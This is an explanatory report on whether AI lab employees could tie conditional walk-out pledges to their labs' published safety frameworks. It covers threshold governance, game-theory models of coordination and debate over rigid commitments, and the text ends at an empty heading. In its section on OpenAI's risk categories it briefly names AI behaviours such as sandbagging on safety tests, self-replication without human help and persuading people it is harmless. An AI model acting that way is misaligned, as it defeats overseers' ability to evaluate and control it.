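# Tying AI lab employees' pledges to the lab's own published safety framework

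## Conditional pledges and published safety frameworks

A conditional pledge is a promise by employees to take a stated action, such as stopping work or resigning, if a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI would like staff at the companies building it to make such pledges, so that they decide in advance which line their employer must not cross.

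A conditional pledge has to state its condition, and a published safety framework could supply one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers (or "labs"), each publish a safety framework, which is a policy on which AI capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Employees could promise to stop work if the company breaks its own policy. How well this would work depends on what the frameworks contain, who interprets them and how often the companies rewrite them.

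### Why employees would wait for one another

An engineer who quits a large lab over safety concerns has very little effect, because the lab has other engineers and can hire more. But the engineer may lose a great deal. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, lists lost income, career damage and, for many foreign staff in the United States, loss of the right to stay. A worker on an H-1B visa has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing the job. The proposal hypothesizes that researchers with misgivings keep working partly because they feel powerless alone.

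The labs are in much the same position towards each other. Lawfare describes their race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. Its example is the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

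A conditional pledge is easier to sign because nobody has to act until enough people have signed. At that point the signatories act together, and there are enough of them for the employer to feel the loss. Each signatory has to be willing to act if enough colleagues join, but doesn't have to believe that they will.

The LessWrong proposal applies this to the whole industry. Each signatory would agree to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months, provided that at least N employees at every frontier lab sign the same statement. The proposal leaves both numbers open and tentatively lists seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. "Walking away" covers anything other than capabilities work, from taking a sabbatical or unpaid leave to coming to the office and refusing to do anything but safety research. A survey would first find out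 whether staff would accept any version of the pledge. A website would then check that signatories work at the labs, keep their names secret until the condition was met, and publish a running count for each lab under a code letter, so that people could see when the pledge was close to taking effect and prepare for it.

This plan has practical problems, several of which the author points out. No one has a way to verify a work email address without some risk that the employer will notice. Chinese researchers may face consequences well beyond losing a job, yet a pledge that requires N signatures at every lab fails if too few staff at any one lab sign. A commenter on the post suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walk-out would slow it less than the organisers hope. The author replied that the labs still need their researchers,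 but conceded that the time when a walk-out could have a major effect may be running out.

The more important gap for this report is that the condition is a head count and doesn't depend on what any lab does. If the count reached N everywhere when nothing alarming had happened, staff at a careful lab would have to stop work along with staff at a reckless one. Nobody would have to do anything if a lab did something alarming while the count was N minus one. The author treats the matter as unsettled, and asks readers whether the condition should be different and what future evidence would make them more likely to sign.

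A pledge could include two separate conditions. It might bind nobody until N people have signed, which addresses the fear of acting alone, and then require signers to stop work only if the lab crosses a stated line, which addresses whether there is good reason to act. The lab's safety framework might supply that line.

### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), to September 19, 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed with the Preparedness Framework, dated December 18, 2023, and Google DeepMind with the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three frameworks have since changed, the RSP most often.

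The core of such a document is a set of capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the lab calls for stronger security, deployment and monitoring safeguards. For example, in an earlier edition of the RSP, Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It attached two safeguards to this threshold, both from the third of its AI Safety Levels (ASL), a graded set of protections. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard protects against misuse of the model, and the ASL-3 Security Standard protects against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it.

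A rule then sets out which safeguards a model needs once it passes a threshold. Under a 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. If the model had passed one, Anthropic first had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirm in a follow-up assessment that the model needed nothing stronger.

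This is an if-then commitment, which takes the form "if a model can do X, measures Y must be in place, or we delay". The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example close to Anthropic's. It concerns a model able to advise a malicious novice well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

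The conditional form has outlasted the documents that introduced it. By December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed a similar condition for the whole industry. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

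### The trigger in four parts

An employee pledge can use the if-then commitment and add a consequence. In its simplest form, the trigger would be "the lab trains past its stated threshold without its stated safeguards". Four things must exist before anyone has to stop work: a threshold, a finding that a model has crossed it, a list of safeguards, and a finding that some of them are missing.

The governance sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) show who decides each of these. Of the bodies in the table, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees separate from the board, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal panel whose members the company's leadership appoints.

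| Part of the trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them in consultation with the Trust | The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes; the CEO or a delegate decides |
| Finding that a model has crossed it | Staff draft a risk report; the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer rule on it | The Safety Advisory Group judges from test results and other evidence; the CEO or a delegate has the final say |
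| List of safeguards | The company writes its own plan, and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry | The company writes guidelines for each threshold |
| Finding that safeguards are missing | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group assesses; the CEO or a delegate decides; the board may reverse the decision |

Every cell names people inside the company or on the bodies that govern it. Since the trigger needs all four parts, a lab could avoid it by preventing any one of them. It could raise the threshold, decline to find that a model had crossed it, shorten the list, or judge the existing safeguards good enough. A lab may have sound reasons for each of these decisions, but they will still affect whether and when an employee's pledge takes effect.

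The finding on capability is a matter of judgment even for people doing their best. The decisive experiment for a weapons threshold would be to have novices try to build a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so labs use easier tests and reason from the results. The Carnegie Endowment concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Labs can therefore end up making statements that fall short of a finding. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the higher of the two levels in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, said that the company now believed the model met the threshold. A pledge that required a finding would not have taken effect until the second statement, and OpenAI chose when to make both.

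The lab also employs the people who do the testing. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Either way, a pledge that relies on the lab's findings can work only if the lab keeps a group able to make them.

Another difficulty is that the list of safeguards may be vague or missing. Carnegie Endowment notes that Google DeepMind's first framework did not match particular safeguards to particular thresholds and left the company to choose case by case. A pledge triggered by missing safeguards would have had no definite list to check against. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified any safeguards for its Critical level, and committed instead to halt further development until it had. It did write guidelines for the lower level,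 High, but the test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this wording would suit any dangerous capability at any level, and so does not show how much protection is enough. Two employees applying that standard to the same evidence could disagree about whether to walk out.

The verb "trains past" in a pledge suits OpenAI's Critical level, which requires safeguards during development. At the High level, most safeguards are due only when OpenAI deploys the model, although security controls apply earlier. A lab could therefore train a model well beyond High, with no protection yet against misuse by the public, and still comply fully with the framework.

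Outsiders have a role, within limits that the labs set. Anthropic commits to an external review whenever the Trust asks for one, and also when a risk report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version has significant redactions. The reviewers publish their opinion, but the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide. An annual third-party review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing and if suitable ones are available.

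Employees can see some of the evidence. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 staff and lightly redacted ones with everyone who has regular clearance, while OpenAI's staff may ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. A pledge could therefore let the signatories, or someone they trust, make the two findings themselves, though they would still be using the lab's thresholds and list.

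### Which text the trigger refers to

Because labs amend their frameworks, a pledge also has to specify which version it refers to. A current-text trigger refers to the version in force at the time, including any amendments made since the pledge was signed. A fixed-text trigger refers to one dated version, whatever the lab publishes afterwards. A weakening trigger requires signatories to act when the lab makes its framework less demanding, even if no model has crossed a threshold.

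The choice matters in practice because labs revise their frameworks. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pledge must also name the right document, since "OpenAI's safety framework" could now mean either of two. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach.

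### Whether employees have made such a pledge

No employee pledge is known to be conditional on a lab's safety framework, but this has not been fully checked, and a private agreement among colleagues might leave no public trace. The closest known thing to a pledge is the LessWrong post, a proposal whose author was not in a position to organise it. The best-known employee letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), is a petition to the US government. Its text, reprinted in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not mention any lab's framework or commit its signatories to act.

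Employees can already invoke the frameworks without a pledge, though with milder effect. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of the RSP, anonymously if they wish, and promises to investigate promptly, protect them from retaliation and update the board quarterly. OpenAI has a comparable channel for concerns about the Preparedness Framework. Both companies investigate themselves and decide on the remedy. A pledge would add a consequence that the company doesn't control. No lab is known to have faced such a consequence, so the only way to test a framework-based trigger is to apply it to past events and see whether they would have met it.

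## The case for using the lab's own framework

Employees planning a pledge can use the limits in the lab's safety framework instead of setting their own. Management has already accepted those limits in public, and the framework comes with definitions, published evidence and a procedure for reporting breaches. It is also a text that staff who barely know each other can all read. This may matter most, because a walk-out works only if enough people decide at about the same time that the lab has exceeded a limit.

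### A line the lab has already accepted

In the May 2025 edition of the RSP, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. In the original 2023 version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Employees who pledge to stop work if the company breaks such a commitment are asking it only to keep its word. Management would find it hard to call the demand extreme or ill-informed because the company wrote the commitment itself.

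Using the lab's own framework also makes the pledge easier to sign. An engineer who trusts the company and thinks a catastrophe unlikely could still sign, because the pledge requires nothing of them as long as the company keeps its word. If activists wrote the red line instead, the same engineer would have to accept the activists' view of the danger. Some executives might even welcome such a pledge, since rivals and regulators have more reason to believe a promise that the staff will enforce.

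The lab has also benefited somewhat from making the promise. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' commitments, recommends that labs announce their good actions, partly to get credit and partly because the announcement makes them more likely to follow through. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer, similarly thinks that even commitments a lab can break push it to act. A pledge would strengthen that push by giving the lab more to lose if it takes the credit and then doesn't follow through. GovAI notes that the frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

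However, the argument applies only to the lab's firm promises, and Anthropic now promises less than it did. In the July 2026 RSP, Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements, but describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments". Staff who walked out over a missed goal couldn't claim the company had broken its word. Anthropic still makes some firmer commitments. For example, it says it will keep protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its current ASL-3 measures. Employees who want their pledge to rely on the lab's own word have to tie it to commitments like this one.

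### Definitions that employees would struggle to write

Colleagues might quickly agree to stop work if the company builds something "too dangerous", then spend months deciding what that means. The lab's framework already contains much of the definition they need. For example, the July 2026 RSP has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace the scarce expert such a team would otherwise have to recruit from a worldwide pool of perhaps hundreds.

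The threshold for automated research is more intricate. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. The second condition requires progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improved threefold in a normal year, the combined gain would be 9 times, and doubled progress would raise it to about 81 times (9 × 9).

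Even this wording left it unclear whether a model crosses the threshold when overall AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this would not count. Employees writing their own threshold might have missed the case and discovered it in the middle of a dispute, with their jobs at stake.

The example also shows the limits of borrowing the lab's framework. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and an employee who thinks the July decision was wrong has to accept it or leave that clause out of the pledge. The framework is more useful where it lists safeguards that staff can check. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifier guards (automated filters that block dangerous exchanges) at least as robust as the first ones it deployed, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from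 the filters, and rewards for outsiders who find ways round them. An engineer can find out whether the company has switched off a filter much more easily than they can judge whether a model could stand in for a world-leading weapons specialist.

### Published evidence and internal channels

Staff also need to know whether the lab has crossed the line set in their pledge, and the lab's own reports provide some of the evidence. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, in addition to the system cards it publishes with new models. Each report covers every model the public can use. It also covers models in internal use that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those in earlier reports. The company must give its test results, describe its protections and discuss how well they work. It must also disclose noteworthy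 departures from the practices it described in the previous report.

Anthropic's most useful commitment for a pledge is to discuss whether it believes it has crossed any of its thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching safety standard. Signatories could pledge to stop work if Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that a model had crossed a threshold and that the company did not meet the standard. Nobody could then accuse them of misreading the evidence. But the company would choose the wording, and might avoid a plain statement if it knew that employees would then stop work. The standard is also one of the industry-wide recommendations, so Anthropic could admit that it fell short, argue that the benefits justify the risks, and still comply with its policy.

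External reviewers, when Anthropic uses them, could provide a second opinion. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, and reviewers may publish their concerns if they leave out confidential information. A pledge could count a reviewer's published disagreement as evidence that the lab has crossed the line.

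An employee who suspects a breach can also report it through the company's reporting channel, anonymously if they prefer. Section 4 of the July 2026 RSP lets staff choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to document the report and its findings, and to take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action if it confirms the complaint. The board's quarterly updates also cover reports that the investigation did not confirm. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company will notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

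Anthropic protects people who make reports from retaliation, and it promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

A pledge could build on this procedure by requiring signatories to file a report first and to stop work only if the lab fails to fix the problem within a set time. That would give the lab a chance to correct an honest mistake and show that the signatories had tried the ordinary route. But in the RSP, Anthropic doesn't promise to tell the reporter or other staff what an investigation found, so the board could learn of a confirmed breach without the signatories finding out. The procedure also covers only non-compliance with the policy, not dangerous decisions that the policy allows. Finally, Anthropic protects employees from retaliation for making a report, but not for refusing to work.

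### How a public text lets people act together

An employee who is sure the lab has crossed the line still has to wonder whether colleagues agree. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, analysed the same problem among the citizens of a state. Citizens can stop a ruler from violating their rights if they resist together, but first they must agree on what counts as a violation. Otherwise some will resist while others see nothing wrong, and the ruler will survive. A constitution gives them a shared answer. A ruler who expects united resistance whenever he oversteps the constitution's limits has an interest in respecting them, and Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing.

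*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) describes a simple version of the game. A leader decides whether to take wealth from one or both of two people, who then decide simultaneously whether to challenge him. A challenge costs something whether or not it succeeds, and it succeeds only if both people make it. Each successful seizure costs the victim 6 units and gives the leader 3, and the rest is lost. If the leader robs both people, each has reason to challenge him only if the other will. He can instead rob one and give the other 1 of his 3 units. In a single round, a beneficiary who cares only about money will never challenge him, so the victim has no reason to try. Weingast's remedy depends on the game being repeated, because each person can then base future help on whether the other helped before.

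Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that a lasting constitution must create focal points, which are answers that people converge on because each expects the others to choose them. In an AI lab, the employees correspond to the citizens, the leadership to the ruler and the safety framework to the constitution. A published framework is an obvious candidate for a focal point because staff in different teams and countries can read the same text, and each knows that the others can too.

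A later model, in Hadfield and Weingast's *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), is closer to a workplace. Two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, and each has a view of what counts as a breach of contract that nobody else can observe. If one buyer refuses to deal with the seller for one period, the seller can ignore it, but a boycott by both is enough to deter a breach. To coordinate, the buyers need a public standard for sorting breaches from acceptable conduct, and each needs to know that the other uses it. The standard can differ from a buyer's own opinions as long as it matches them often enough that the buyer would rather bear the losses from an occasional boycott than have no deterrent at all.

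An employee who thinks the framework misses the main danger has little reason to give up a salary to defend it. So one test of a framework-based pledge is whether the framework satisfies the people without whom the walk-out would fail, even if it doesn't satisfy everyone.

### An illustration with 100 signatories

A made-up example illustrates how much a clear text could help. Suppose 100 employees have signed a pledge, and a walk-out works if at least 60 take part. The lab then does something questionable, and each signatory decides independently whether it has crossed the line. If each has a 50% chance of deciding that it has, the chance that at least 60 walk out is about 3%. If clearer wording raises each person's chance to 70%, the chance of success rises to about 99%.

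The change is so large because individual differences mostly cancel out in a group of 100. At 50%, the number who walk out will usually be within about 5 of 50, so reaching 60 is very unlikely. At 70%, it will usually be within about 5 of 70, so at least 60 is almost certain. The same effect guards against false alarms. If the lab has done nothing wrong and each person has a 30% chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise, the chance of at least 60 people walking out is less than one in a million.

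Colleagues talk to one another, read the same reports and trust the same senior people, so their judgments are correlated. In the extreme case, they always reach the same verdict, and the group is no more reliable than one person.

| Chance that each signatory judges the line crossed | Chance that at least 60 act, if judgments are independent | Chance that at least 60 act, if all judge alike |
|---|---|---|
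| 50% | about 3% | 50% |
| 60% | about 54% | 60% |
| 70% | about 99% | 70% |

Correlation therefore makes a walk-out more likely to succeed when the wording is vague and less likely when it is clear. The result is similar in a milder case. Suppose that three times in four the evidence looks damning and each signatory has a 90% chance of judging the line crossed, while one time in four the lab publishes a reassuring analysis and the chance drops to 10%. The average is still 70%, but the walk-out now succeeds only about 75% of the time. This is a concern for pledges that use the lab's framework because the signatories may also rely on the lab's account of the facts. A misleading report could sway all of them at once, and more signatories would not help.

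The example also leaves out what signatories expect of one another. Few people would risk their jobs on a walk-out with a 3% chance of success, so a vague pledge would probably do even worse than it does in the example. A clear pledge gives each signatory a further reason to act, since the others are likely to act too.

### Signals that everyone can see

Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, extends Weingast's game to many citizens. A ruler gives each citizen a share of a sum of money, keeps the rest, and loses power if at least a set number of citizens protest. If all citizens see the whole division, they can hold the ruler to a fair share. If each sees only his or her own share, and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler keeps everything, because nobody can tell whether enough others have a grievance. In the model, regular elections solve this problem because everyone knows when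 the next one is due, so a ruler who cancels it gives all citizens the same signal at once.

A framework with fixed dates could provide a similar signal. If Anthropic went more than six months without publishing a Risk Report, every signatory would know without needing technical judgment or access to secret results. A missed report is much less serious than training a dangerous model without safeguards, and few people would resign over a short delay. But a pledge could treat a long, unexplained delay as the equivalent of a cancelled election. Without such a clear signal, signatories would have to act on uncertain evidence. In Fearon's model, citizens who rely on such evidence must sometimes rebel against a ruler who has done nothing wrong, because otherwise the threat of rebellion wouldn't deter misrule.

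Laboratory experiments suggest that a shared text may not be enough. When Cason and Mui had volunteers play the game repeatedly, leaders still tried to set the two responders against each other at least half the time. When a beneficiary sided with a victim, leaders also tended to punish that beneficiary by robbing them next. However, beneficiaries became significantly more likely to resist when the experimenters hid from the leader which responder had challenged him. Leaders also tried to divide the responders much less often when the two could privately tell each other whether they intended to challenge. These messages did more to coordinate resistance than the record of past behaviour.

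A pledge is a message about what someone intends to do, so these results offer some support for having one in addition to the framework. They also support keeping the names secret, as the LessWrong proposal would until its condition is met. But the experiments involved two responders and small payments, and a lab employee has much more to lose.

### Where a framework differs from a constitution

The comparison with a state is imperfect because citizens defend their own rights, whereas a lab that breaks its framework mainly endangers the public. Its employees may even profit from the breach through their shares. That puts them closer to the beneficiary in Cason and Mui's game, who challenges the leader only when motivated by more than money. People who sign a safety pledge presumably care about more than money, but the lab can still try to win over other employees with promotions or bonuses.

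Employees also have power that ordinary citizens lack, because the lab needs them to carry out its plans. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* argues, as an alternative to Weingast's account, that the administrators who have to implement policy constrain rulers, and that constitutional rules reflect a balance of power that already exists. If the same is true of labs, a framework will restrain management only while management needs the staff who care about it and can't easily replace them, however clearly the framework is worded.

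The most serious difference is that the lab, unlike a constitutional ruler, can rewrite the rules alone. In a passage from their work on seventeenth-century England, reprinted in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, Douglass North and Weingast argue that rules a sovereign can readily revise have very different effects from the same rules when the sovereign can't revise them. England's solution was to give Parliament a central role alongside the Crown and to make the courts independent of the Crown. Anthropic's board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the RSP, but no body of employees has a vote.

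Hadfield and Weingast reach a similar conclusion from their model. A shared standard can support a boycott only if people expect it to remain stable and someone neutral and independent settles disputes about its meaning. Anthropic's framework is public and fairly general, which their model also requires. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes the judgment calls on what it means. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so signatories could learn of a change only on that day.

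## The case for red lines written independently of the lab

A lab that can rewrite its framework on its own can also change what a pledge based on that framework requires. Employees could prevent this by writing the red line themselves, in words the lab cannot amend. A framework can also leave out dangers that worry employees or set its thresholds at the wrong level. And if employees have pledged to walk out when the lab finds that a threshold has been crossed, the lab may become less willing to make that finding.

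### Avoiding the trigger without changing course

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that scores above its warning level on an automated test of cyber skills. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, that score is only an indication. The Safety Advisory Group makes the finding by "holistic judgment" and may first ask for deeper research. The group also decides whether the framework covers the model when that is unclear. Any of these decisions could keep a pledge from taking effect while the company trained the model it had planned.

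The company can also change the framework's text. OpenAI's August 2026 rewrite came as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A lab learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, so the wording is most likely to change just when the pledge might start to matter.

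In the labs' defence, revising a framework can be slow, and the new version may be stricter. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's February 2026 revision, says he began pushing for it a year earlier and that it took a great deal of effort. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced tougher monitoring along with its rewrite, and that the monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. A fixed-text trigger would also deal with amendments, though not with interpretation. An independent line solves the interpretation problem only if someone other than the lab decides whether the lab has crossed it, and that person will still need evidence that the lab holds.

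### Dangers the framework leaves out

OpenAI sets thresholds only for what it calls Tracked Categories. To become one, a capability must create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | It can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm |
| Measurable | It can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
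| Severe | A plausible scenario ends with thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost, or with so little skill, using the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People suffer the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it |

OpenAI's 2025 framework set High or Critical thresholds for three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It listed five others for further research, without such thresholds. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, and "sandbagging", where a model performs worse on a safety test than it could. Persuasion, which the 2023 version covered, is on neither list. None of these six dangers could by itself trigger a pledge that relied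 on OpenAI's thresholds.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects most strongly to the removal of persuasion as a risk category. In the 2023 version, a model reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. People whom a model has persuaded may not want to reverse the resulting harm, and the model might also persuade them that it is harmless, which weakens the argument OpenAI could make that such harm builds up gradually and can be reversed. The 2023 version also had a category for "unknown unknowns", dangers not yet identified. OpenAI now intends to update the framework when it learns of a new danger, which thezvi thinks defeats the purpose of preparing for surprises.

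Other fears may never fit the criteria. An engineer might worry mainly that executives will use a powerful model to gain political control, and no test of the model would measure that.

A defender of the criteria can reply that a pledge needs a measurable danger even more than a company policy does, because signatories have to agree on when the danger has arrived. Experts disagreed about the 2025 changes. Fortune (2025) reported that some praised the clearer categories and the greater emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication. A lab may also control a danger by other means. OpenAI has separate rules against using its products for political manipulation, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes testing alignment and monitoring behaviour when the company uses models internally.

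The best available evidence of what employees fear is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, whose 1,224 signatories, by thezvi's count, warned that automated research could push AI "beyond our ability to understand or control". OpenAI's framework covers self-improvement, but its table of thresholds requires only security controls for a model at the High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category in which crossing a threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Employees who fear losing control of a self-improving model care most about those safeguards, and crossing a self-improvement threshold would not trigger them.

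### Thresholds in the wrong place

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement shows how a red line can come too late. A model crosses it by acting as a superhuman research scientist, or by speeding up progress so much that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. At that pace, the lab would complete about three generations in three months before it could confirm that the first had crossed the line. thezvi expects at least four, since each new model would help build the next, and concludes that by then it would be far too late to act. The speed test is only a backstop, however, and the lab might recognise a superhuman researcher sooner.

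The High threshold depends on an equally debatable choice of baseline year. A model reaches it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. thezvi argued in 2025 that models would already have been very close to the threshold if OpenAI had used 2021 as its baseline.

A red line can also be too strict. When Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it called this a "precautionary and provisional action" (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). It could no longer make a good case that the model posed little risk of helping novices build weapons. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-funded randomised trial. If the safeguards had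 not been ready, employees with a strict pledge might have walked out over a danger nobody could demonstrate, and fewer colleagues might have believed them the next time.

These errors do not show that employees would choose better thresholds. Outsiders don't have the lab's unpublished test results, and most employees see only some of them. But signatories could keep the lab's definition of a capability and change the safeguard it triggers. For example, OpenAI applies misalignment safeguards to models with High cyber capability, and signatories could require the same safeguards for models that reach High in self-improvement.

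### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Attaching a penalty to a framework could also make the framework worse. If staff will stop work when a model crosses a threshold without the required safeguards, the lab has a reason to write vaguer thresholds and to conclude that its models fall below them. Karnofsky argued in February 2026 that commitments in the old RSP had created this kind of pressure inside Anthropic.

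In 2023 he worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its RSP, and then led the drafting of version 3.0, in which the company dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. He was therefore defending his own work, though he presented the argument as his personal view.

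Karnofsky thinks a rigid commitment makes the wrong choice harder when it rests on good predictions about the future, but can force the company to spend heavily on something that does little for safety when the predictions are bad. He thinks the old RSP was prone to the second problem because its writers started from the abstract question of what it would take to keep risk low and worked back to a list of safeguards, without asking whether Anthropic could put them in place in time.

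Karnofsky's evidence from ASL-3 is mixed. The deployment standard's goal, making models hard to trick into helping with weapons, was ambitious but proved achievable. Researchers gave priority to new filters largely because of the RSP, and many other teams had to build the filters into the company's products, keep running costs down, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure that partners offering the models elsewhere used the same protections. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the RSP, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

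The ASL-3 security standard worked less well. It led Anthropic to build up its security staff and systems, and especially to limit how fast data could leave its network, to make model weights harder to steal. But staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded such insiders, and he thinks the company would probably have met that narrower standard without the new limits on outgoing data. He also worries that the focus on weights distracted from many small improvements to ordinary security.

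Karnofsky's main evidence came from the preparations for ASL-4. The old RSP said little about this level, but people generally took it to mean protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Teams could either attempt projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive soon.

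In Karnofsky's view, a finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have badly damaged Anthropic, with little benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the capability or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable findings, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Karnofsky prefers public goals that are ambitious, achievable and very likely to be useful. He suggests that a runner trying to beat a personal record will run faster than one trying to beat the world record. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is supposed to contain such goals. If the company misses one, it will be embarrassed, its leaders will be annoyed and performance reviews will reflect the failure. Karnofsky thinks most of the old RSP's force came from this sort of friction, because everyone at the company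 knew that leadership had publicly endorsed the goal. He also expects risk reports to be more honest if the company no longer has to stop when a conclusion is unwelcome.

Beyond the filters, he still credits the old policy with providing models for regulation and leading Anthropic to publish more about its risks. Writing a public report on its ASL-3 safeguards helped the company find its weakest points, and staff later hesitated to loosen protections because they would have to explain the change in the next update. Anthropic likewise counts stronger safeguards among the old policy's successes.

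### How far the argument holds

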